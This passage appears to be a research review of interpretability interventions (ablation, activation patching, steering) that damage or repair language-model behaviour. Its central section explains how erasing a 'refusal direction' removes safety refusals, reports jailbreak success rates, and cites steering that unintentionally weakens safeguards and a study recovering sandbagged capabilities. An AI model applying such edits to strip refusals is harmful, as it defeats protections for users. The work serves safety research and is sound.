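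Switching off all eight heads in one layer left average accuracy close to normal, so no particular set of heads in a single layer seemed responsible for the recovery. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, the larger of the two small models kept its accuracy above 50% until 90% of the numbers were corrupted, compared with 40% before that training. Its accuracy on intact sequences barely changed.

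### Restoring one head or all of them

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tests restoration after zero ablation more directly. Restoring a single head while the damaged model read the prompt usually ended the aphasia, but the model then produced garbage. Under the k-of-n rule for parallel components, reversing any one edit of a minimal set should bring the original behaviour back. Most of the sets were close to minimal, because the search had trimmed them until no further head could be dropped. The prediction fails because the sets were minimal for producing aphasia, and restoring one head disrupted the aphasia without making the model healthy again.

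The restored head also carried its output from a healthy run into a network where the other heads were still off. That mixture may be as far from what the later layers normally receive as the original damage was. Random directions could end the aphasia, which suggests that it was a fragile state.

The researchers also gave the models 15 short questions that tested comprehension and repetition. These are a better measure of repair because nonsensical output gets no points.

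| Condition | Median number correct, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 8.5 |
| Heads off | 4 |
| Best single head restored | 5.5 |
| All heads restored | 8 |

In 41 of the 54 cases, switching off the heads made the model lose at least two correct answers. Restoring all the heads recovered at least half of the lost answers in 39 of these 41 cases and every lost answer in 16. Restoring only the best single head recovered at least half in 10 cases and all of them in 4, although for most sets the researchers tested only eight heads this way.

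The intact Llama-2-7B-chat answers only 7 of the 15 questions correctly, so a restored score of 7 is a full recovery for that model. It scored 7 or 8 after full restoration in four of its five cases and 5 in the other. One of those four cases is not evidence of recovery, because the score was still 7 after 42 heads were switched off. The intact score is low partly because the marking is strict. Five questions require the model to repeat a word or sentence exactly, and both intact Llama-2 models fail all five. For example, the larger model replied "Sure! Breakfast." when asked to repeat "breakfast".

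The Qwen3.5 models give a clearer test because they answer 13 or 14 questions correctly when intact. Restoring all heads brought them to within one answer of their intact score in 13 of 16 cases and to 8 correct answers in the other three. In one case, switching off five heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B cut its score from 13 to 0, and restoring only the best of the five brought it back to 13.

Work on pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, also suggests that broad restoration works. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights and compared the pruned model's attention head outputs with the full model's. Adding the lost part of those outputs back to the pruned model restored it effectively. Like the aphasia experiment, this relied on a record of what the intact model computes.

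### Restoring a behaviour without finding the fault

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies skills added to models, with nothing removed. The researchers taught each simple skill, such as shifting a row of digits to the left, by training 20 vectors to place before the input. Most skills worked well alone. When a model had to apply two in a single call, its average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with at least 88.2% when it applied them in separate calls.

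Patching, which copies an internal state from a working run into a failing one, raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of these, it also did better than copying in a state from the wrong skill, so the content of the state mattered. But the researchers found no common cause. Mean ablation at their selected sites made no difference in any of 32 cases, and steering restored none. With one fixed site per model, patching beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases, on a rougher measure based on the first digit.

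As with the neuron in the Nobel Peace Prize circuit, a transplanted state can restore the answer by bypassing the fault, wherever the fault is.

Repair by training had a different drawback. After the researchers retrained one skill on eight examples of the combined task, that skill's median accuracy on its original task fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and the skill they edited. Including examples of the original task in the retraining kept this accuracy between 88.9% and 99.0%, but used twice as many examples.

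### Damage from a single weight

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) notes that deleting a single "super weight" can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by several orders of magnitude. A super weight produces unusually large activations that persist across many layers.

Restoring a removed weight's old value reverses the damage exactly, so damage and repair take the same number of edits. Even if the old value has been lost, it may be recoverable. In LLaMA 2 7B, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute restored the super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value.

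Not every model has an obvious weight of this kind. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. Qwen's largest weights were bigger than those of OLMo-1B, where super weights are critical. Size alone therefore does not identify super weights, and finding a single edit that damages a model may take some effort.

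### When removal is the repair

Some components make a model worse at a task, so the repair is to remove them. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searched for small sets of attention heads whose removal improves performance. In SmolLM3, removing one such set raised accuracy on unseen arithmetic questions from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains in the paper's main results were only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

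The study does not establish what those heads were doing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a clearer case of suppression, in which disabling a small fraction of heads recovered abilities that four models had been withholding.

Deleting components can repair a model only if the model can already produce the right behaviour and something else is outweighing it. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes that removing a few attention heads settles a competition between circuits. On one task, doing so gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions. In a seven-billion-parameter model, removing too many heads (about 200 on one task and 400 on another) made every correct prediction wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones.

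## Why is releasing an answer easier than restoring a refusal?

A model that refuses a request can often still produce the answer, so making it comply only requires removing whatever outweighs that answer. Restoring the refusal is harder, in large part because the model has to write the refusal as text, and a useful safeguard has to refuse some requests while answering others. An influential result from 2024 suggested that refusal works like a switch, which would make restoring it about as easy as removing it, but that comparison leaves out these two demands.

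### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activation on harmful requests with the average on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction in the residual stream, now called the refusal direction. Erasing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

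Refusal looks symmetric, because moving the activation along one direction turns it on or off. By number of layers edited, turning it on was even the smaller change, since Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer to induce refusal but erased it throughout the network to remove refusal.

The two tests used different requests, however. The exact reverse of the damage would be to restore refusals of harmful requests that a model has started to answer. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this as a baseline in *AlphaSteer*. They exposed three models to seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and added a refusal direction while the models ran. The share of attacks that failed rose from about half to 100% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 21% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 99% in Gemma-2-9B. The models' internals were intact,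 so this was recovery from a misleading input, but a single added direction was enough to stop nearly all the attacks.

The attempted repair was not usable. Llama went from answering 92.4% of safe questions to 4.0%, and Gemma went from 82.0% to 6.0%. A working safeguard distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses nearly everything has not regained that ability. Qwen still answered 71.6% of the safe questions, but its accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 96% to 1%, so some of its blocked attacks may have produced damaged text instead of refusals.

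Refusal is easier to remove than to restore partly because the model already answers harmless requests, so the same edit can be applied to every request. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, erasing the refusal direction changed scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 1.4 percentage points. Restoring refusal requires an edit that affects only some requests.

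### Copying a refusal from one run to another

Liu and colleagues' matched prompts avoid this difficulty because both contain the same harmless question, with options A and B. One prompt includes an instruction to withhold the answer for safety reasons and reply "REFUSE". Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, always did so. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still identify the right answer without error when the model refused.

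To release the answer, they copied the residual stream at the last position of the prompt from the answering run into the refusing run. To restore the refusal, they copied it from the refusing run into the answering run. An output counted as an answer if it began with the right letter, and as a refusal if it contained a word such as "refuse", "cannot" or "sorry", so the same output could count as both.

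| Positions copied | Release: right answer | Release: refusal wording | Restoration: right answer | Restoration: refusal wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

Copying one position released the answer every time, but copying one in the opposite direction never produced a refusal. Refusals appeared only when the researchers copied more positions, and reached 84% with three. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "broken symmetry". The restoration figures all come from the earliest of the three layers tested, while the layer varies for the release figures.

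Copying just one attention head, just the attention output or just the MLP output at three positions neither released an answer nor restored a refusal. The two directions therefore looked equally hard by the number of components involved.

### Does the gap survive equal standards?

The paper's main measure of the gap is how often the right letter scores higher, using the model's internal scores for A and B instead of its text. The rate is 100% in the answering run and 50% in the refusing run. It is 100% after the release patch and 50% after the opposite patch. Liu and colleagues report the difference between the two patches as a "locality gap" of 0.50 and take it as evidence that one position can't restore suppression.

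But 50% is the refusing run's own value, and also what guessing between two letters would give. Each patch moved the measure all the way to the value of the run that supplied the activations. A perfectly symmetric network would produce the same gap:

gap = value in the answering run − value in the refusing run = 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50

This measure therefore gives no evidence of asymmetry in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper notes that the opposite patch also narrowed the right letter's lead over the wrong one, as suppression should.

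The generated text is better evidence, but it shows a narrower difference than the paper claims. Restoring from a single position left 50% of answers correct at the earliest layer, 34% at the middle one and none at the latest. So one position was enough to stop the model from answering, just as one was enough to make it answer, but the patch did not produce a refusal in place of the answer.

The standard for release was also more lenient. After a one-position release, half of the outputs still contained refusal wording but counted as successes because they began with the right letter. If success requires the right answer and no refusal wording, full release takes three positions, and the same number brings refusals back in 84% of cases. The gap at three positions is 16 percentage points, far less than the gap between 100% and zero.

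An answer here is a single letter, and the model chooses its first token from the position the researchers copied. A refusal can take several tokens. While writing the later ones, the model keeps reading information from the rest of the prompt, most of which still comes from the run whose prompt requested an answer. A patch might therefore start a refusal that this information then disrupts.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. In another control, Liu and colleagues had the model write a sentence beginning with A or B. They asked for the right option in one prompt and ordered the wrong one in the other. Patching switched the first letter every time in both directions, but release was harder when measured by the exact form of the sentence, which patching reproduced in only 17% of cases when the target was the right option, compared with 100% when it was the wrong one.

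### Is the asymmetry specific to refusal?

The paper's main evidence that refusal is special comes from a control that tells the model to choose the wrong option. In this control, patching one position worked in both directions in Qwen2.5-7B and nearly did in Llama-3.1-8B. But the wrong option is still one of the two letters the question offers, so the control removes both the need to refuse and the need to leave the A/B format.

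Liu and colleagues instructed the model to output C, PASS, SKIP or NONE, with 256 examples for each, and a one-position patch released the right answer every time. They report no patch in the opposite direction for these targets. Such a patch could help show whether the asymmetry is specific to refusal. If it failed to restore PASS, the asymmetry would apply to any reply outside the expected pair. The letter C would be the most useful test, because it lies outside the pair but is no longer than an ordinary answer.

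The number of positions is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. When Liu and colleagues added a fourth position to the three that had restored 84% of refusals, refusals fell to zero and every answer was correct again. Under the k-of-n rule, copying more from the refusing run should never weaken the refusal, so the rule fails here. The first three positions hold formatting tokens around the start of the model's turn, and the fourth lies just before them. They attribute the reversal to interference between positions, but did not test other combinations.

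### Other models and freer prompts

In five of the seven models in the main comparison, a one-position patch released every answer. The opposite patch never produced a refusal in six of the seven, and produced one in 17% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the most consistent evidence for the asymmetry, although it depends on the lenient standard for release. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, one-position patches did not change the text in either direction.

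The evidence for asymmetry in those two larger models is the internal scores for A and B, where release reached 1.00 and suppression is listed as 0.00. The meaning of that zero is unclear because the paper treats it as no suppression in the Qwen models but describes the same figure in Llama as below the refusing run's baseline of 0.664. If both Llama figures count right answers, the patch suppressed the answer more than the refusing prompt did.

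Liu and colleagues also tested requests for harmful speeches, discussion threads and blog posts. Of 108 candidate pairs of requests, they kept the 66 in which the model reliably answered one version and refused the other. Releasing an answer worked in 59% to 64% of cases at each of the three layers tested. Restoring a refusal worked in 45% of cases at the earliest layer, 2% at the middle one and none at the latest. The paper's main reported gap, about 60 percentage points, is an average over the two later layers, and the gap at the earliest layer was only 19 points.

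Restoring a refusal may thus depend on intervening early enough. In the earlier recovery experiments on damaged number sequences, patching the damaged position stopped helping once the relevant information had moved elsewhere. Something similar could happen to a refusal, although the experiments with free-form requests don't trace where its information goes.

### Why the average difference is not a dial

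A patch copies a complete state from a real run. Steering is a stricter test of the switch idea, because it relies on one direction working for many questions. Liu and colleagues subtracted the answering activation from the refusing one in each of 256 matched pairs and averaged the differences. The average direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the total squared length of these differences at the three layers they analysed.

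Despite that concentration, the direction was not a reliable control. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding half of the average difference at one layer eliminated every answer, but refusals reached 84% only with four times as much, or twice the average difference. Removing the direction could bring answers back, but increasing the strength of the removal did not steadily bring back more.

| Model | Removing the direction | Adding the direction |
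|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Releases answers | Produces refusals at high strength |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Releases answers | Produces refusals at one tested layer |
| Mistral-7B | Ends refusals, releases half the answers | Produces refusals at one tested layer |
| Two Gemma-4 models | Releases answers | Produces no refusals |
| Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | No effect | No effect |

Only the two Gemma models show a sharp asymmetry in this test. In the two larger Qwen models, the direction held 72% to 91% of the energy and had no effect on behaviour either way.

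The shared direction can account for a large share of the energy and still leave out something important. If 85% of the squared length lies along that direction, the typical remainder is √(0.15/0.85), or about 0.42 times as long as the shared part. The details needed for a coherent refusal could lie in that remainder. Energy also measures only how far the activations move, and later layers may respond strongly to a small movement but not to a large one.

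### Refusing harm and obeying an order to refuse

The refusals in the matched experiment are instructed responses to harmless questions, whereas a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests without being told to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that these two kinds of refusal respond differently to steering. They asked how many directions an experimenter needs to induce and suppress a behaviour reliably. Their measure is fairer than most because it counts only coherent outputs as successes, both for inducing a behaviour and for suppressing it.

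For refusals of harmful requests, a single direction was enough both to remove refusals and to induce them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Several different directions worked about equally well, so the result does not show that the network contains only one. It supports the view that removing and inducing refusals are symmetric for the refusals that matter most for safety, although the addition test again used harmless requests and so did not require selectivity.

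Wang and colleagues derived the directions for refusals in general contexts from pairs of refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless request. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing them did not suppress refusals in Llama in any of four test settings, and it damaged the text in Qwen. The directions taken from harmful requests also did little to stop a model from obeying an order to refuse everything.

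The asymmetry that Liu and colleagues report may therefore not carry over to ordinary safety refusals. The two papers also report different results for refusals that follow an instruction. In the same Llama model, Liu and colleagues removed a single direction and refusals fell from 100% to zero. They computed that direction from matched prompts that differed only in the instruction, while Wang and colleagues computed theirs from complete replies. Researchers may therefore fail to control refusal because of how they looked for the direction, even if a suitable one exists.

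### Restoring refusals selectively

AlphaSteer tries to bring refusals back without making the model refuse everything. Ordinary steering adds the same vector r to every activation h. Sheng and colleagues instead calculate the added vector from the activation itself:

new activation = h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. They choose Δ to meet two conditions:

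Δh ≈ 0 for harmless requests

Δh ≈ r for harmful requests

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Harmless requests give (3, 0) and (5, 0), while harmful ones give (3, 2) and (5, 2). A matrix that multiplies r by half the second number adds nothing to the harmless activations and exactly r to the harmful ones. The directions in which harmless activations have no component are called their null space. Real activations have some component in nearly every direction, so the method treats the directions with the smallest harmless components as the null space. It then fits Δ within those directions to add something close to r to harmful activations.

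The results were much better than with a fixed vector.

| Model | Attacks that failed: before, fixed vector, AlphaSteer | Safe questions answered: before, fixed vector, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 50%, 100%, 92% | 92.4%, 4.0%, 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21%, 100%, 97% | 97.2%, 71.6%, 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25%, 99%, 98% | 82.0%, 6.0%, 79.2% |

Accuracy on school mathematics stayed within three percentage points of the original in all three models. One of the seven attacks still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama. Sheng and colleagues did not establish how well the method works on larger models or on reasoning models.

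Selective restoration is therefore possible with little effect on ordinary use, but it requires more information than removal. Erasing refusal requires one direction, whereas AlphaSteer requires a matrix at each steered layer and representative examples of the harmless requests it must leave alone. The push towards refusal is still a single vector, so the extra information is used to determine when the network should refuse.

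### Weakening refusals by accident

Refusal can also weaken when nobody is trying to change it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models towards traits such as openness or self-awareness and measured their response to harmful requests (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, so unintended changes do not always damage a safeguard.

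The effect depended on how closely the steering vector aligned with the refusal direction. In the five larger models, the correlation between this alignment and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 under one type of attack. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Vectors that pointed towards refusal protected the models, but one that Li and colleagues examined more closely also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Strengthening refusal by accident can therefore have the same flaw as deliberately adding the refusal direction.

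Removing the overlap from the steering vector reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% in the larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal also depends on other directions, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. So removing a direction may repair little of the damage even when that direction predicts the damage very well.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) had more success by searching for the harmful part of each steering vector. They optimised a direction to remove, aiming to restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the intended steering effect, and avoid increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate across three traits and seven attack scenarios.

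| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors removed most of the damage from steering and kept, on average, 88% to 113% of its intended effect. Like the damage, the repair needed only one direction, but finding that direction took an optimisation with three sets of prompts, whereas the damage was a by-product of steering. The repairers also knew which vector had caused the damage and could have restored the original model by switching it off, though that would have removed the intended effect too.

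A test in which Li and Kasneci dropped the last two goals shows most clearly why selectivity matters. For one trait in Llama, the full method left attack success 1.6 percentage points above the unsteered model and slightly reduced false refusals. Without the two goals, attack success fell to 0.7 points below the unsteered model but false refusals rose by 50 points, so the second vector would look like the better repair if judged only by attack success.

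Steering can also weaken a safeguard in ways that an ordinary safety test misses. Goyal and Daumé III, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. One method explicitly separates these mistaken refusals from justified ones. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the answer rate on such harmless requests from 84% to 93%, and lowered the safety score on ordinary harmful requests only from 97% to 94%. But when jailbreak prompts were added to the same harmful requests, steering lowered the safety score from 55% to 30%.

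### Removing a trait against adding it back

Refusal experiments confound removing a behaviour with adding one, because releasing an answer removes a refusal and adds an answer. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, using features of ordinary writing. They steered three models towards traits such as wealth-seeking and found that the style of the text changed too. Some answers lost formality or depth of reasoning, while others gained them.

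They scored each feature as 0 if it was absent, 1 if moderately present and 2 if strongly present. For six features, they selected texts that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other, then tried to move them back with a second vector while the first stayed in place. They subtracted the feature's vector if steering had introduced the feature, and added it if steering had eliminated the feature. An attempt succeeded if the text returned to its original score. Both operations were therefore repairs that used the same kind of edit, one to restore a score of 0 and the other to restore a score of 2.

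Removing an unwanted feature succeeded in 83% of cases, and adding back a lost one succeeded in 74%. The gap was much larger for depth of reasoning, where the rates were 96% and 63%. This supports the idea that removing a behaviour is easier than building one, whether or not the removal counts as damage. The difference can be modest, though, and adding a feature back usually worked.

Even this comparison may overstate how well removal works. A text can score 0 for depth of reasoning because the model now writes plainly or because it writes badly, but it has to contain actual reasoning to score 2. Adarsh and colleagues read 484 of the successful outputs and found that 74% were free of defects, 16% were repetitive and 4% were nonsensical. Those figures combine additions and removals, so we can't tell from them whether damaged text accounts for part of the nine-point difference.

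## Why does steering break correct answers and leave wrong ones unfixed?

A model's natural errors, unlike induced ones, usually have no working run to compare against. Steering meant to fix these errors often breaks correct answers about as readily as it fixes wrong ones, largely because the steering direction contains no information about which answer is right in a given case. Some of the apparent damage is arithmetic, since even random changes to a model's answers will seem destructive if the model is usually wrong.

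The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that an edit corrects, and the break rate is the share of initially correct answers that it makes wrong.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on medical triage. Two models were given 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A hazard counted as a hit if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care", and a miss otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65 hits (45%). Yet when a linear probe on its activations compared a random hazardous case with a random harmless one, it ranked the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time.

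Basu and colleagues call the difference a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the two figures aren't on the same scale, and the gap is probably smaller than it looks. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only where a text came from would score about 83% on the probe's measure. A better keyword list also raises the model's hit rate from 45% to 73%.

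They then tried four ways of turning misses into hits. Steerling-8B, the second model, routes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts whose values a researcher can set by hand, so they changed the 20 most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they first used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into separate features, and raised the features linked to hazards. The other two methods, which were nearly identical, added the average difference between hits and misses to Qwen's activations, one at layer 22 (which the paper calls patching) and the other at layer 23 (steering).

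| Edit | Misses fixed | Hits broken | Total hits, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 47, 39 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 47, 44 |
| Autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 65, 65 |
| Patching, strong | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 65, 76 |
| Steering, weak | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 65, 65 |
| Random direction, weak | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 65, 65 |
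| Steering, strongest | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 65, 80 |

The first two rows cover only the doctor-written hazards. Basu and colleagues attribute the zeros in the third row to later layers compensating for the edit. An edit that never took effect would also explain the zeros. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so even a useless edit, if applied, should have changed a few answers.

### The base-rate calculation

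In the random-concept control, steering broke 62% of correct answers and fixed 31% of wrong ones, but the total number correct fell only from 47 to 44 out of 132. The twofold difference in rates may therefore overstate how much easier breaking is than fixing.

Suppose that the edit knows nothing about the right answer. It discards a share r of the model's answers and draws new ones, each of which is right with probability p, whatever the old answer was. Then:

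fix rate = r × p

break rate = r × (1 − p)

Adding the two rates, 0.31 and 0.62, gives r = 0.92 (the sum is 0.93 if the rates are rounded first). Dividing the fix rate by r gives p = 0.33. So redrawing about 92% of the answers, each with a 33% chance of being right, reproduces both rates. This fit alone is weak evidence, because two unknowns can nearly always be made to fit two rates. Stronger evidence is that p is close to 36%, the unedited model's accuracy on these cases. The edited model was about as accurate as before, but it got different cases right.

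The ratio of the rate of breaking correct answers to the rate of fixing wrong ones is (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that a new answer is right. When p is a third, the ratio is two to one. If the new answers were right 90% of the time, the same blind redraw would fix wrong answers at nine times the rate it broke correct ones. Neither ratio is evidence about whether networks are easier to damage than to repair.

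To find the real effect on accuracy, one has to weight each rate by the number of cases it applies to, as *HalluPrism* (2026) does in a paper on models that process images and text. If a is the accuracy before the edit, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate

Under a blind redraw, this simplifies to r × (p − a), which is zero when the new answers are as good as the old ones. Basu and colleagues instead subtract the break rate from the fix rate, which gives −31 percentage points for the random control, but the actual loss was three hits in 132, or 2.3 points. Above 50% accuracy, the weights reverse, and a one-point rise in the break rate lowers accuracy more than a one-point rise in the fix rate raises it.

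### Did the steering change the answers, or did the sampling?

Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers at temperature 1.0, meaning the model picked each token at random in proportion to its probability. They fixed the random seed, so rerunning the unedited model should reproduce its text. But an edit that shifts the probabilities even slightly can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

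Sampling probably explains most of the redraw. The random control set concepts to zero whose average activation was already only about 0.0001, and so small a change seems unlikely to replace 92% of the answers by itself. Running the untouched model again with a different seed would settle this, but the paper reports no such run. The true figure is also likely to be somewhat below 92%, because hits depended on the type of hazard. Steerling caught seven of nine paediatric emergencies and none of ten errors in reconciling medication lists, so a fresh sample should agree with the old one more often than a blind redraw would. The edits to hazard concepts fit the formula with r at about 73%, which may be closer to the normal variation between samples.

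For patching and steering in Qwen, Basu and colleagues switched to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, and far fewer answers changed. Weak steering fixed five answers and broke five, while a random direction fixed seven and broke seven. Randomly redrawing the answers at the model's own 45% hit rate would also give equal counts on average. Even some of these changes may come from the switch in decoding, because the 65 hits and 79 misses used as starting groups came from the sampled baseline.

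The strongest steering fixed 24% of misses and broke only 6% of hits, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. By the same formula, its new answers were right about 80% of the time. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, a random direction fixed three misses and broke nine hits, while the steering direction had a net gain of ten. These results are tentative. The researchers computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on, and the counts cover only hazardous cases, so the steered model may simply have raised the alarm more often, including for harmless messages.

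### An error signal does not contain the answer

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to recognise wrong answers. The probes worked moderately well in the larger models. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction at one layer and one token position, using six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

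They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that a single push at one place is too crude. A simpler difficulty is that a direction shared by all 500 questions may indicate that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't contain the correct name or date to replace it.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses this difficulty as a formula for systems that flag doubtful claims and have the model rewrite them:

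reduction in errors = (wrong claims × share flagged × share then fixed) − (right claims × share flagged × share then broken)

If the system flags a wrong claim and supplies the correct value, it can fix a large share of errors. If it only flags the claim, the model has to try again unaided, and it will fix almost none of its errors about obscure facts it never learned. Detecting more of those errors then doesn't improve accuracy. When a model makes almost no mistakes, there is almost nothing to fix, but the system will still sometimes flag a correct claim, which can lower accuracy.

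Missing knowledge can't explain every failure, though. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a solution, a probe could tell successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of about 0.94, on the same scale as the 98.2% in the triage study. The researchers derived steering directions in three ways, including directly optimising the vector to make correct final answers more likely.

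None of them reliably helped. In the main tests on attention heads, the best settings corrected five of 256 puzzles and spoiled three or four others. Steering all 22 heads along the probe's direction corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more frequently changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse. To compare these counts with the rates above, we would need to know how many puzzles the model solved without steering. The model clearly had much of the skill the task needs, but steering failed to bring out more of it. One likely reason is that a direction representing "this attempt is going well" does not specify which two numbers to combine next.

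Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, offer a geometric explanation for the gap between decoding and control. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probes relied on different directions in the residual stream, and in the later layers these directions were nearly at right angles.

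In a simplified example, an activation has only two numbers. A probe can read the right option from the first, while later layers use the second to determine the model's choice. Changing the first number changes the probe's reading but not the model's answer. Adding a fixed amount to the second pushes the model towards the same option on every question, which helps on some and hurts on others. A correction that works on all of them has to read the first number for each question and adjust the second to match. Park and colleagues built a method that does this with the actual directions in a model's activations, and it raised accuracy more than earlier interventions did.

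The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe for the right option was 21 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B itself. On a set of school science questions, the probe was no more accurate than the model, so a method that relies on the probe has little room to improve the model's answers.

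### Removing a minus sign, right or wrong

A fixed direction can change a model's answers strongly and precisely but still be a poor way to correct them. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions to determinants and integrals that were made wrong by a single sign error. Since a sign is either plus or minus, changing a wrong one always corrects it. They found that layers near the end of each of five models wrote the sign, and they subtracted a "minus" direction there.

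In Llama-3.3-70B, this edit changed 42 minus signs in faulty determinant solutions, and 33 of those changes were corrections. It also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. Across all the models and tasks, a random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 minus signs in faulty solutions. The effect therefore depended on the direction, but the edit removed minus signs in general, not just wrong ones. Adding the refusal direction to every request has the same weakness.

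The same kind of edit sometimes did less damage. On integrals, it corrected 13 of 35 wrong minus signs in Qwen2.5-72B and broke none of the correct ones. In Phi-4 it fixed or broke almost nothing, changing ten of 281 minus signs in faulty solutions. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the choice of sign, and on determinants the model typically favored its chosen sign by a wide margin. Across models and tasks, the edits changed between 4% and 93% of targeted signs on new cases, although the researchers had located the responsible layers about equally well everywhere.

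Agarwal and colleagues also transplanted average activations between correct and faulty solutions. Activations from correct solutions repaired almost nothing. Activations from faulty ones, at the highest strength, broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral-Small but none of 130 in Llama. The researchers explain that repairs failed because some layers push towards minus whether or not minus is right, so an activation from a correct solution looks just like a faulty one there. Averaging probably makes repair even harder, since an average over many correct solutions does not include the sign that a particular problem needs. The patching experiments with matched prompts avoided the averaging problem by copying activations from a run on nearly the same input.

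### Leaving a wrong action without reaching the right one

When a model has more than two options, steering can also replace one mistake with another. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, examined this in models that can use external tools. These models must choose whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. SAKIKO, their auditing method, first sorts a model's errors by type, such as calling a tool when it should have declined. It then adds a direction specific to an error type only when a classifier, called the router, detects signs of that type in the activations.

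In Phi-3.5-mini, the router picked out 293 decisions, of which 200 were wrong and 93 were correct.

| Decision before | Decision after | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Correct | Unchanged | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The edit fixed 107 wrong decisions and broke 52 correct ones, for a net gain of 55. But it fixed 54% of the wrong decisions and broke 56% of the correct ones, so accuracy improved only because the router had selected more than twice as many wrong decisions as correct ones. With an even mix, the same rates would have produced a small loss. The base rate made this edit look better than it was, whereas in the triage study it made the random control look destructive.

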